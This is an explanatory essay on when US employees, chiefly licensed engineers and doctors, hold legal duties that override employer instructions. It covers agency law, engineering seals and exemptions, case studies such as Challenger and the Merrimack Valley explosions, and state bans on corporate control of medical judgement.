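# Can employed engineers hold duties that override their employer's instructions?

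## What it means for a duty to outrank an employer's instruction

Some employees in the United States have legal duties that their employer may not order them to break. The law requires them to do something, or to refuse to do it, whatever the employer wants. The best-known examples are licensed engineers, doctors, company lawyers and the employees who certify aircraft as safe, though their duties differ considerably in strength. Such duties are exceptions, since most employees must do what their employer tells them, within limits, and can lose their job if they don't.

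Suppose a manager hands an engineer the drawing for a steel lifting frame and orders her to approve it. She has checked the calculations and thinks the frame could fail under full load. The manager listens to her concern, disagrees, and repeats the order.

### Where the law starts

In law, the engineer is the company's agent, someone who acts on its behalf and under its control. The basic rule for agents is in section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of judge-made law on which US courts rely heavily. An agent must comply with "all lawful instructions" about the work she does for the principal, here her employer. The California Labor Code's *Section 2856* (2025) similarly requires employees to "substantially comply" with the employer's directions about the job, unless obedience is impossible or unlawful or would impose new and unreasonable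 burdens.

Neither rule has an exception for an instruction that the employee merely thinks is dangerous, so the engineer's doubts about the frame, however well founded, do not by themselves release her from the manager's order. Another law would release her if it made approving the drawing unlawful, because her duty to obey does not cover orders to act unlawfully. Her duty under that law outranks the manager's instruction in the sense that she no longer has to obey it, though she gains no authority over him.

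A duty that outranks an instruction does not by itself protect the engineer's job. At-will employment is the default in every U.S. state except Montana. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) defines it as the rule that either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. (Most other countries let employers dismiss people only for cause.) So the manager does not have to show that the engineer disobeyed a lawful order or did anything wrong.

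The at-will rule has exceptions. The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025) lists some forbidden reasons for firing someone, including discrimination, retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe practices, and an employee's refusal to do something illegal. People with a signed contract, a union agreement or a public-sector job may fall outside the rule altogether. In Montana, a 1987 act requires employers to have good cause for firing someone after a probationary period, but limits damages to four years of lost wages. In any other state, an engineer who refuses a lawful order to approve a drawing may have none of these protections.

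### Refusing, stopping, reporting and keeping the job

A legislature could help the engineer in four different ways, and people often talk as if any one of them included the others.

An engineer could have a legal duty to refuse to approve a drawing of a frame that she believes is unsafe. Her refusal would then be lawful and her manager's order to approve it would not, but refusing would not make the frame safer. The manager could ask another engineer to approve the drawing or, if approval is only a company custom, build the frame without it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), whose Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on anonymised cases, has considered a very similar case. A quality control engineer at a boiler manufacturer tested a new supplier's valves, found that they could be unsafe, and rejected the first shipment. A supervisor overruled the engineer, then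 fired the engineer for insubordination after the engineer went to senior management. The Board called the firing unethical, but it had no power to reinstate the engineer or stop the valves from being used.

A veto is stronger, because nobody can lawfully build the frame until the engineer consents. To create one, the legislature has to write a rule that binds people other than her, such as a rule that the company must not build, or that an official must not issue a permit, without her approval. The engineer's seal works roughly like this on many building projects. The manager cannot get around a veto by turning to another engineer, unless the law accepts that engineer's approval as well.

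The power to veto an employer's instruction does not protect an engineer's job. In *James Van Kirk v. Burns & McDonnell Engineering Company, Inc* (2016), the Missouri Court of Appeals discussed an earlier case about a helicopter pilot named Lay, who lost his job after refusing to make three flights in bad weather. A federal aviation regulation made the pilot the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft, so Lay could lawfully refuse to fly. He sued and lost. The earlier court found that nothing in the regulation stopped an employer from firing a pilot whose judgement differed from its own.

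The legislature might instead require the engineer to tell someone. Lawyers distinguish reporting up, to higher levels of the organisation, from reporting out, to someone beyond it. The frame still gets built if the person she tells does nothing, so it matters whom she tells. In NSPE's *City Engineer* (1988), a city engineer warned the city administrator that the sewage works lacked the capacity for the rainy season. He ordered her to discuss the problem only with him, but she went privately to members of the city council and other officials. The Board found that she had still failed in her duty. The "proper authorities" were probably the state's water pollution officials, and she should have gone to them once she was reasonably certain that the city would not act. The Board also admitted that engineers who do this will often lose their jobs.

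The duty to report also depends on what is at stake. In an earlier opinion, Case 82-5, NSPE's Board considered an engineer at a large industrial company who kept objecting to a subcontractor's plans as poorly designed and too expensive. Public safety was not in question, so the Board held that the engineer had an ethical right, but not an obligation, to keep objecting.

Protection from retaliation is a legal remedy for an employee whose employer punishes her for refusing an instruction or reporting a problem. It applies after the punishment and concerns her employment, not the design she objected to. The case of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, shows how separate the two can be. In January 2018 David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, sent the company's directors a report on faults in the Titan submersible, and the company fired him after a meeting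 about it the next day. According to BBC News' *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, which runs a scheme to protect whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him and his wife. By December the couple had given up, and he withdrew the complaint as part of the settlement. The Titan imploded in June 2023, killing the five people aboard.

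OSHA later answered its critics by saying, correctly, that its programme covers only retaliation and that the Coast Guard had jurisdiction over the vessel's safety. Even if OSHA had quickly found for Lochridge, the remedy would have been for him, and OceanGate could have kept diving. But the Coast Guard's own investigators thought the government missed a chance to intervene early because OSHA was slow, so a retaliation case can at least alert someone with the power to act. They also found, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. Weak protection therefore harms more than the one employee, because colleagues who see it fail learn to keep quiet.

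### Why a contract or a professional code is weaker

The source of a duty matters about as much as its wording. Suppose the engineer's contract said that no drawing would go out without her approval. The company could still overrule her. As law professor Deborah DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, a principal can give an agent new instructions or end the agent's authority, even when doing so breaks a contract between them. Section 3.10 of the 2006 Restatement, for which DeMott was the Reporter, lets a principal revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between the two. The company would most likely owe the engineer money, but the frame would get built. The workers who will stand under it are not parties to the contract and have no say in whether the company keeps to it. A legislature can take this power away from the principal, and DeMott cites a Maryland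 law on hotels that does so, but she calls it unusual.

A promise in a staff handbook is weaker still. NCSL counts 41 states, plus the District of Columbia, that recognise implied contracts of employment, and a handbook can create one. Employers can prevent this with a clear disclaimer, and can reserve the right to change the policy at any time.

A professional code places no legal obligation on an engineer's employer, which never agreed to it. Under NSPE's code, an engineer must not sign or seal unsafe plans, and if her employer insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. If she is fired for this, she cannot count on a court to protect her. Many states have a public-policy exception, which lets an at-will employee sue over a firing that violates a clear public policy, but NCSL found that most of these states look for that policy only in constitutions and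 statutes. A minority also consider other sources, such as regulations or professional codes.

Missouri is a useful test because its licensing rules for engineers include a passage almost identical to one in the NSPE code of the 1980s. Engineers whose judgement is overruled when public safety is in danger must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. James Van Kirk alleged that he had worked for the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell for about a decade when he complained that unlicensed staff were doing engineering work on a refinery project, and that the company had hoisted a boiler over pipes full of volatile chemicals with workers underneath. Shortly afterwards, he alleged, a supervisor singled him out at a team meeting, and the firm fired him three days later. The Missouri Court of Appeals had to take his allegations as true at that stage of the case.

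Burns argued that the licensing rule was as vague as the pilot's "final authority". The court disagreed because the engineer's rule required a specific act, reporting, while the pilot's regulation left him to make a judgement call. The engineer alleged that the firm had fired him for reporting, and his claim could go ahead. In Missouri such a claim has to rest on a constitution, a statute, or a regulation or rule made by a governmental body, so the same sentence in NSPE's private code would not have supported it.

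Van Kirk's victory was limited. Burns fired him in April 2009, and the ruling that he had a case to argue came only in March 2016. Burns had also gone ahead with the lift despite his complaint that no properly licensed engineer had planned it. The pilot's regulation had the full force of federal law and still did not save his job. In most states the rule must have legal force, but it must also be specific about what the employee has to do.

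Licence conditions have a further advantage over a contract between one company and one engineer, because they bind every licensed engineer the company might turn to next. Replacing an engineer who refuses an order does not make the order lawful when the manager gives it to another licensed engineer. The manager could still find an engineer who honestly thinks the frame is fine.

### Four questions to ask of any such duty

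Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1943 that calling a man a fiduciary, someone bound to serve another's interests loyally, "only begins analysis". One still has to ask "To whom is he a fiduciary?" and what he owes them. DeMott (2015) makes the same point about agents in *Defining agency and its scope*, and the same questions apply to the engineer with the drawing.

An employer can release an employee from a duty she owes only to the employer. Section 8.06 of the Restatement allows this for an agent's duties of loyalty, provided the principal knows the relevant facts when consenting. Only a duty to somebody else, such as the public or a patient, survives the employer's consent. NSPE's code requires engineers to serve their employers as "faithful agents or trustees" and to hold public safety paramount, and in 1988 the Board clarified that the public comes first when these duties conflict.

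An employer can often go ahead without the employee's cooperation. Burns lifted its boiler and OceanGate dived its submersible over the objections of the people who knew the risks.

An employer can replace an engineer who resists an instruction without firing her. In the 1988 sewage case, the administrator wrote to a technician who worked under the city engineer, put him in charge of the whole sanitary system, and told him to report any interference. The engineer kept her title, on probation, but lost control of the plant. A law against retaliatory firing would not have covered this, and the Board faulted her for letting a non-engineer take over her authority.

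An employee who has to sue to enforce the duty needs money and stamina, and Lochridge and his wife ran out of both. A regulator has more of each, but the right one has to hear about the problem. OSHA emailed his warning to someone at the Coast Guard who had moved to another job, and the Coast Guard never followed up.

In US law, some employees hold duties that override their employer's instructions on some decisions. The four questions help to sort out which employees and which decisions.

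The question is harder for AI safety staff, meaning employees of an AI developer who test its models for dangers, build safeguards or advise on release. A case like the engineer's drawing might be a manager ordering a tester to mark a model as ready for release when she thinks its safeguards don't work. If she is an at-will employee in California, she starts in the same legal position as the engineer. Section 2856 obliges her to follow lawful directions, and Section 2922, quoted in ALFA International's *California 2024 LE Compendium* (2024), lets the company end her job on notice. Those sections don't settle whether any law makes the order unlawful, gives her a say over the release, requires her to warn anyone or protects her if she does. They also leave open whether a court or regulator could enforce such a law if a legislature wrote one.

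## Requiring a licensed engineer's signature

Anyone designing a duty that overrides an employer's instructions must first decide which decision it will protect. American engineering law protects a narrow one, whether to seal the drawings. Engineers have no legal say in whether a company builds a bridge, where it goes or how much it costs. But on most such projects, the drawings cannot legally be used until a licensed engineer has sealed them, and someone outside the company checks for the seal.

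### From the licence to the building permit

Each state licenses its own engineers under its general power to protect the public. An NSPE task force found that most state laws define engineering in similar terms, as work that takes engineering training and involves "safeguarding life, health, or property". Anyone who does such work needs a licence, unless they work under a licensed engineer who takes responsibility for it, or the state exempts them. Getting a licence normally takes a degree, two exams and four years of supervised experience. The laws are similar partly because the state boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which drafts a Model Law for legislatures and *Model Rules* that boards can adapt as regulations.

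To seal a drawing, an engineer must be licensed and have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 196-25* (2023) defines as authority to make all the engineering decisions. According to the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024), responsible charge requires full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, including the ability to change, reject or approve it while it is under way and at the end.

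Under this definition, an employed engineer whose manager can overrule her on the thickness of a beam does not control the work, so she is not in responsible charge and may not lawfully seal the drawing. A manager who imposes a thinner beam therefore loses the seal he needs.

The seal is a stamp, now often electronic, that carries the engineer's name and licence number. By using it, she certifies that she did or directed the work and takes responsibility for its accuracy and completeness, according to NCEES's *NTSB Report on Gas Explosion Emphasizes Role of Engineering Licensure*. The licensed engineer who signs and seals a design is its engineer of record, and she is personally responsible for it even though her employer collects the fee.

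A permit office rejects unsealed plans because the law makes the seal a condition of the application. Utah's statute, which CounselStack publishes, requires a seal on plans filed for a building permit or given to a client who would take them as final. The permit official usually can't recheck all the calculations, so she looks for the seal and sends back plans without one. Without a permit the owner cannot lawfully build, and a contractor who starts anyway risks a stop-work order. An engineer's refusal to seal the plans therefore binds owners and contractors who have never met her.

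An engineer who seals unsafe work can lose her licence and, with it, much of her income. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a critical connection, and the structural engineers had not checked the change. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of the engineer of record and the project engineer who worked under him. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988, rejecting the argument that responsibility for the connection had passed to the fabricator.

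Boards can also impose fines. In a disciplinary order approved by the Oklahoma Attorney General's office in 2026, the state's board imposed fines totalling $20,000 and required an engineer to take a college course in engineering ethics before he could reactivate his licence. Working for a company doesn't always protect an engineer from lawsuits either. According to Nanaimo Law's *Engineers' Liability*, clients in Canada can sue the individual engineers of an incorporated firm.

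### When somebody overrules the engineer

An engineer can stop a drawing by refusing to seal it. Licensing rules also impose a duty to speak up, whether or not the document needs a seal. The Missouri rule that helped James Van Kirk is one example. NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires an overruled engineer to notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate", and the NCEES model has almost the same wording. Neither document identifies the appropriate authority.

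The binding versions differ. Colorado's rule, which Justia publishes, and Louisiana's, *La. Admin. Code tit. 46 § LXI-2503*, adapt the same idea. North Carolina's transport department summarises that state's version in its ethics training (NCDOT, 2026). Ontario's duty is in section 72 of Regulation 941, which Professional Engineers Ontario's *Professional Misconduct* reproduces, and failing to comply with it counts as misconduct.

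| Rule | When the duty applies | Whom the engineer must tell |
|---|---|---|
| NCEES model | Somebody overrules her and the public is in danger | Employer or client, and any other appropriate authority |
| NSPE code | Somebody overrules her and life or property is in danger | Employer or client, and any other appropriate authority |
| Colorado | Somebody overrules her and the public is in danger | Employer or client "and/or" any other appropriate authority |
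| North Carolina | Somebody overrules her and the public is in danger | Employer, client, contractor or other affected parties, and regulatory agencies |
| Louisiana | A "nontechnical authority" overrules her | The proper authority, about dangerous conditions she has observed |
| Ontario | A "non-technical authority" overrules her on work whose technical adequacy is her responsibility | Her employer |

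Read literally, Colorado's "and/or" lets an engineer meet her duty by telling only the employer who has just overruled her. Ontario's clause requires her only to explain the likely consequences to her employer, and it does not apply if the person overruling her is a senior engineer. A separate Ontario clause covers some of the gap by making it misconduct not to correct or report a situation that she believes may endanger the public, but it does not specify whom to tell. North Carolina's clause is the most useful of the six because it makes clear that she must notify a regulator.

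An engineer who warns the right person may still achieve nothing. NSPE's ethics board considered a case in which an engineer thought a building might eventually collapse, told the client, and telephoned the county building official, who never called back. In another case, a town supervisor agreed to look into an engineer's warning, but no action followed. The board conceded in the second case that it had "no black and white standard" for how far an engineer must go after that. An engineer who can refuse to seal the work is in a much stronger position, because the official needs her seal.

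### The industrial exemption

If her company builds the lifting frame in its own factory for its own use, the engineer probably has no seal to withhold. Most states have an industrial exemption, which lets employees of manufacturers and similar firms do engineering without a licence, though the details vary a good deal. NSPE's *After Tragedy, Calls to End License Exemption* counts 53 states and territories with some form of licensing exemption.

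Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, after its state engineer found untrained people drawing up the maps that settlers filed with their claims to water. The early laws mainly covered engineers who sold their services to the public. When states later required a licence for engineering work in general, industrial employers wanted their own staff exempted. They argued that a manufacturer, unlike a homeowner, can tell a good engineer from a bad one, and that the company can already be sued over what it makes. That is a decent argument about the buyer of the engineering, but it is weaker for the workers under the frame or the people who live next to the plant, who did not choose the engineer and may not survive to sue.

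Nobody keeps a register of unlicensed engineers, so their number has to be estimated. People in the profession most often say that four in five American engineers have no licence, and a rough check gives a similar figure. Adding up every state's licences would count many engineers more than once. In Ohio, for example, about half of the 30,000 registered engineers and surveyors live in other states, according to John Greenhalge, who runs the state's licensing board (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, 2025). Counting engineers only where they live gives roughly half a million licence holders, against about 1.7 million people in engineering jobs. That leaves about 70 per cent without a licence, and probably more, since some licence holders have retired. Some unlicensed engineers work under a licensed engineer or for the federal government, so not all of them rely on the industrial exemption, but most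 American engineers probably never need a seal.

NSPE's board has discussed an engineer whose managers had no engineering degrees and could not do the calculations. State law did not require him to sign or seal the documents, and the federal mine safety agency seemed uninterested in the building code unless an accident happened. He still had an ethical duty to protect the public, but he could not put pressure on the company by withholding his signature.

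### The Merrimack Valley explosions

In 2018 Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource, was replacing an old cast iron gas main in the city of Lawrence with a plastic one. Both mains carried low-pressure gas, supplied from a high-pressure system through regulators. The regulators opened or closed according to the pressure they detected through small pipes called sensing lines. At one station, the sensing lines still ran to the old main.

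On 13 September a crew cut the old main off from the system. The pressure inside it fell, so the regulators opened fully and high-pressure gas flowed into the pipes that fed stoves and boilers. An 18-year-old man died, 22 people went to hospital, and fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings.

The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), gives the full history. The crew had followed its instructions, but the plans mistakenly left out moving the sensing lines.

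The field engineer who prepared the plans had joined the company soon after graduating and had about a year's experience when he got the project. He was not yet eligible to take the final licensing exam. Two of his superiors were licensed, and their jobs required them to review and sign off the project. Neither sealed the plans or was in responsible charge of them, because Massachusetts exempted utilities and the company did not ask for a seal. His immediate boss told investigators he did not look at every step of every project. The director above him, who approved projects costing over $1 million, said his reviews were at a higher level.

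Some people at the company knew about the problem. In 2016 a construction leader emailed someone in the department that maintained the regulators to say that the lines would eventually have to move. He later signed reviews of the project without objecting that the plans left this out. The person he had emailed left the company, and by 2018 almost the whole project team had changed.

Nobody overruled an engineer in Lawrence, but the exemption meant that no single person had to understand the whole plan and answer for it. Requiring a signature gives one person that responsibility, which is a benefit even when everyone agrees.

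The NTSB's evidence that a seal would have prevented the explosions is suggestive but not strong. It concluded that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission, but it did not separate the effects of the two measures. It named weak engineering management as the probable cause. Two licensed engineers had also approved the project and missed the problem. The case for the seal depends on believing that they would have read the plans properly if their own licences had been at stake. That seems likely but not certain, and NSPE, which campaigns against the exemption, accepts that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident.

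The NTSB asked Massachusetts to end its exemption for utilities in November 2018, and the governor signed a law on 31 December. In September 2019 it asked the other states that exempt gas projects to do the same. It counted 31 such states in its letters to governors (NTSB, 2019) and later corrected this to 34. NSPE counts only 16 states that exempt public utilities as such, so the total depends on how one reads the statutes.

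The legislatures that acted mostly narrowed the exemption. Massachusetts requires a seal on gas plans that "could pose a material risk to public safety", and left its utilities regulator to decide which those are. The regulator issued its final rules in September 2021, three years after the explosions, according to ACEC/MA, the state's association of engineering companies. Virginia's law took effect in January 2021. According to NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020), a licensed engineer must be in responsible charge of any gas project that poses a material risk, and the utility must show why a project does not. NSPE's *New York Lawmakers Aim to End PE Exemption* reports that the New York senate passed a bill to end the state's exemption. In Congress, senators put an exemption into a pipeline safety bill, and NSPE protested. Staff said the senators had added it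 to win support from both parties.

APGA (2019), the association of publicly owned gas utilities, objected in its comments on the Massachusetts rules that a licence is not the only proof of skill. The gas company NiSource objected that sealing every routine connection would delay more important work. It agreed to have engineers seal its complex projects from January 2019, and the NTSB accepted this.

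### The Challenger launch

In the case of the space shuttle Challenger, by contrast, the engineers saw the danger and said so. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and cold made them slower to seal. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised NASA by telephone conference not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

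NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the four managers in the room agreed to recommend a launch. NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so another vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, signed it in Utah and faxed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

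An ordinary engineer's seal would not have changed this, because it applies to a design, and Thiokol had finished designing the boosters years before. The decision that night was whether to fly them in weather colder than on any earlier flight. A state licensing law also could not have made NASA, a federal agency, wait for a state licensee's consent.

If federal law had instead required a responsible engineer's written consent before each launch, the burden of proof would have moved. Boisjoly testified afterwards that the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, which they could not do with their limited data. An engineer who has to certify that something is safe can refuse because she doesn't know whether it is.

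The result would then have depended on who had to sign. Boisjoly and Thompson objected throughout, so if either had been the signer, the launch would almost certainly have been delayed. But a company would most obviously nominate its head of engineering, Lund, who gave way within about half an hour. Perhaps the risk of losing a licence would have made him hold firm. If the rule had let Thiokol choose its signer on the night, Kilminster would have signed again. The law would have had to fix the signer beforehand and choose someone who knew the joint.

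A duty to notify might have helped more than a seal. Thiokol and the NASA managers on the call already knew of the objections, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it. Those officials are a good candidate for the "other authority" in the NCEES wording, but the engineers would have had to realise that these officials had not heard the objection, and then reach them before morning.

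### How a signature fails

If an engineer refuses to sign, the company can look for another who will. The responsible charge requirement makes this harder late in a project, because an engineer who sees only the finished drawings has not controlled the work. But Utah lets an engineer seal work that others partly prepared, after thoroughly reviewing it. None of the rules compared above require the company to tell the second engineer or the permit office that the first one refused. A company can also avoid a refusal by choosing an agreeable engineer at the start.

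An engineer can also seal work she has not read. Ontario makes it misconduct to seal a document "not actually prepared or checked" by the engineer, and in North Carolina she has to be able to show that she was in responsible charge. But a permit official can't tell from the stamp whether she read the plans, so a board is likely to find out only from a complaint or a collapse. Sometimes other people use an engineer's seal on plans she has never seen. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *ATTN*, a warning about people misusing engineers' seals and licence numbers, recommends contacting every licensed professional named on a project to confirm that they worked on it.

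Pressure makes careless sealing more likely. In 2026, members of the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers described project managers and owners pushing them to approve work quickly, and reviewers with no engineering background overriding their judgement. The members were objecting to a proposed change in building approvals, so their accounts don't show how common the problem is.

The law can also require a seal on the wrong decision, as it would have if it had applied to the booster drawings. NiSource's list of projects that need a seal has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It includes replacing a distribution main with more than two connections to the existing system, which would have covered the Lawrence project. But a job with only two connections might fall outside the list, even if it cut off a main that still had sensing lines attached, which was the danger in the Lawrence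 job.

### Sealing work that AI produced

Licensing boards have mostly applied existing rules to AI. North Carolina's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to keep responsible charge over all aspects of the work. They also cover keeping records of the inputs, tools and checks. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool that its rules do not ban, but engineers may not use it to take on work beyond their competence.

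NCEES adopted a position statement on responsible use of AI in August 2025, but it binds nobody until a state adopts it. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 and told them it was not yet part of Idaho law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). The American Society of Civil Engineers has adopted a policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement (ASCE, 2024).

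Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, proposed in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that complaint investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and with professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett expects guidance to stay inconsistent between states for some time, and suggests that firms use AI for administrative work before using it on anything an engineer will seal.

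Responsible charge is hard to define when software has made most of the design choices. North Carolina's rule requires control over the work in progress as well as the final product. An engineer who asks the software for a design and checks only the finished version has little control over the work in progress. She might satisfy the rule by setting the design criteria, testing intermediate results and redoing the critical calculations herself. That takes time, and an employer who bought the software to produce drawings faster has a reason to give her less of it.

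## Barring the employer from directing medical judgment

Responsible charge obliges an engineer to control her own work, but her employer can still set her deadlines and fire her. Many US states take some of these powers away from companies that employ or manage doctors. Their bans on the corporate practice of medicine stop companies not owned by doctors from practising medicine, employing doctors or directing their clinical decisions, although states differ on which of these they forbid and to whom.

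The protection also covers many more decisions for doctors than for engineers. An engineer seals a particular drawing, and an official can check for the seal. A doctor makes dozens of clinical decisions a day, most of which nobody outside the room sees. A legislature therefore can't protect those decisions by requiring a signature, but it can try to bar the employer from interfering in them.

### Where the ban came from

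California's Medical Practice Act forbids treating the sick without a licence. A corporation cannot hold one, so from the late 1920s the state's courts barred companies from treating patients through hired doctors. The California Attorney General (2026) set out this history in a brief to a state appeal court. In a 1938 case, a company argued that it only supplied competent doctors and paid them as independent contractors. The California Supreme Court dismissed this as a "technical distinction", because the doctors' loyalties were just as divided.

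The licensing argument is weak by itself, since the doctors such companies hired did have licences. An earlier Attorney General gave better reasons in 1982. Licensing depends on personal responsibility, and a medical board can take away the licence of a doctor who harms a patient but has no such power over a manager who told her to hurry. A company that stands between doctor and patient also gives the doctor someone else to please. Lawyers have a similar rule against outsiders directing their work. Oregon's Supreme Court gave much the same reasons in 1947 when it barred companies from owning medical practices or employing doctors.

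### Three versions of the ban

California restricts who may own a medical corporation. Doctors may practise through one only if all its shareholders, and all the staff who provide professional services, hold licences. Other for-profit companies generally cannot provide medical care through doctors they employ or contract with. Medical schools, some health maintenance organisations and nonprofit community clinics are exempt, but most hospitals are not, and they contract with separate medical groups instead. Health plans may employ doctors if they keep medical services separate from financial management, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

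Texas bars most hospitals from employing doctors to treat patients. The exceptions show which safeguards the legislature thought could replace the ban. A nonprofit organisation may employ doctors if the Texas Medical Board certifies it and all its directors are practising doctors. Small rural hospitals have also been allowed to employ doctors since 2011, but each needs a chief medical officer, who must tell the Medical Board about anything she believes compromised a doctor's independent judgement. This is useful because the doctor under pressure does not have to report her own employer.

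Illinois lets hospitals employ doctors but not control their clinical decisions. This rule comes from *Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center*, a 1997 Illinois Supreme Court decision. Richard Berlin, a doctor, had signed a five-year contract with a nonprofit hospital. It barred him from competing within 50 miles for two years after he left. He resigned in 1994 and joined a clinic about a mile away. When the hospital tried to enforce the clause, he argued that the whole contract was void because the hospital could not lawfully employ him. Two lower courts agreed.

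The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts and held that the ban did not apply to licensed hospitals. The legislature had authorised hospitals to treat patients, and hospitals already owed those patients a duty of care. Each also had a separate medical staff responsible for the quality of treatment. The legislature later barred hospitals from unreasonably interfering with an employed doctor's judgement in ways that harm her ability to give good care. Berlin's dispute was about a non-compete clause, not a patient's treatment, and any doctor can invoke a ban that makes contracts void just to get out of one.

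These exemptions cover many doctors. Hospitals and corporate entities employed almost 80 per cent of US doctors in 2024, according to *Oregon’s Multi-Pronged Approach to Corporate Influence in Physician Practices*, from Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms.

### Getting round the ban with a friendly doctor

Investors who want to buy a medical practice in a state with a strict ban usually split it in two. They set up a management company, which buys the equipment and other non-medical assets and takes over jobs such as billing and payroll. The medical side stays in a professional corporation owned by a doctor on good terms with the investors. The corporation pays the management company for its services.

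Formally, the doctor is the management company's customer and could replace it as she might replace an accountant, but the contracts can make that impossible. The terms below come from the Attorney General's brief and DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies in the business.

| Contract term | What it gives the management company |
|---|---|
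| It may end the owner's contract at any time | A threat to use whenever she disagrees |
| If that contract ends, her shares pass to a doctor it chooses | A new owner who will probably agree |
| She may not sell her shares without its approval | A veto over who owns the practice |
| The management contract is long, with few ways for the practice to end it | Security against dismissal by its own customer |
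| The practice may borrow only from the management company | Control of its money, often secured on its assets |
| The fee is a share of revenue | A reason to want more billing |

Lawyers call the arrangement that moves the shares a continuity agreement. It is the most important of these terms because it makes the others hard to resist. One example is the fertility practice in *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, the case in which the Attorney General filed his brief. The Becker's article *California attorney general defends state ban on corporate practice of medicine* reports that the practice's doctors sold a 51 per cent stake in 2019 to Women's Care Enterprises, a management company backed by private equity. One of the founders, Dr Surrey, remained the sole owner of the medical corporation.

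The company later told Surrey to fire two of the practice's doctors. One left voluntarily, and Surrey refused to fire the other. According to Henry's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine*, the company then ended Surrey's consulting contract, which triggered its right to replace him as owner. Benesch, a law firm that advises such companies, reports in *California Court Could Upend the Continuity Planning Agreements* (2026) that the new owner fired the remaining doctor.

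In 2024 a Los Angeles judge held that the company had interfered in a clinical decision by replacing Surrey. The judge also held that the agreement's existence alone broke the law, since a doctor who knows that she can lose her practice is already under pressure. The Attorney General supported that view in a March 2026 brief. The brief is not binding, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks it reads the law more broadly than California's courts or legislature have. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, agreed that the company had acted unlawfully but asked the court not to outlaw every replacement right. It warned that almost every friendly-doctor arrangement has one, including those of many nonprofit hospitals. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026.

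Companies have a fair reason to want some right to replace a practice's owner, because she may die or lose her licence, and somebody else must then hold the shares. But that doesn't justify a right to replace her at will. Benesch suggests letting an agreed third party choose the new owner, which would keep the practice running without giving the company the choice.

### What Oregon and California now forbid

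Oregon had banned corporate medicine for nearly 80 years when Ben Bowman, the state's House majority leader, asked why companies were still buying its clinics. The Oregon Legislative Assembly responded by passing SB 951 in 2025 and amended it within weeks through *House Bill 3410* (2025). The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025) the same year.

| | Oregon, SB 951 | California, SB 351 |
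|---|---|---|
| Whom it restricts | Management companies and their owners, directors, staff and contractors | Private equity groups and hedge funds |
| Hospitals | Exempt from the rules on control, but not from those on silencing clauses | Exempt |
| Clauses that silence doctors | Void, except in negotiated settlements or once the job has ended; even then, a doctor may report suspected breaches of the law in good faith | Void if they stop a doctor commenting on quality of care, ethical problems or the investors' methods of raising revenue |
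| Who may sue | Doctors, some other clinicians and practices that have lost money or property | The Attorney General |
| Start of the rules on control | 1 January 2026 for businesses formed since 9 June 2025; 1 January 2029 for older ones | 1 January 2026 |

Both laws bar the investors or managers from deciding how doctors code their treatments for billing, setting the terms of contracts with insurers, or controlling how much time a doctor spends with patients. Oregon's law also bars them from setting pay, work schedules, staffing levels, prices and clinical policies. California's also bars them from owning medical records or choosing equipment.

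California's list covers firing decisions only if they are based "in whole or in part, on clinical competency or proficiency", so a fund could claim to be firing a doctor only to save money. California also lets outsiders advise on the listed matters if a doctor keeps the final responsibility or approval. The right to replace that doctor matters because a friendly one may approve everything the company suggests.

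Oregon directly limits a management company's power to replace a practice's owner. The company may restrict the transfer of the practice's shares only for listed reasons, such as the owner's death, disability or loss of licence. Breach of the management contract is also a listed reason, but it protects the owner less than the others do, because the company usually drafts that contract, and the more duties it contains, the easier it is to find a breach.

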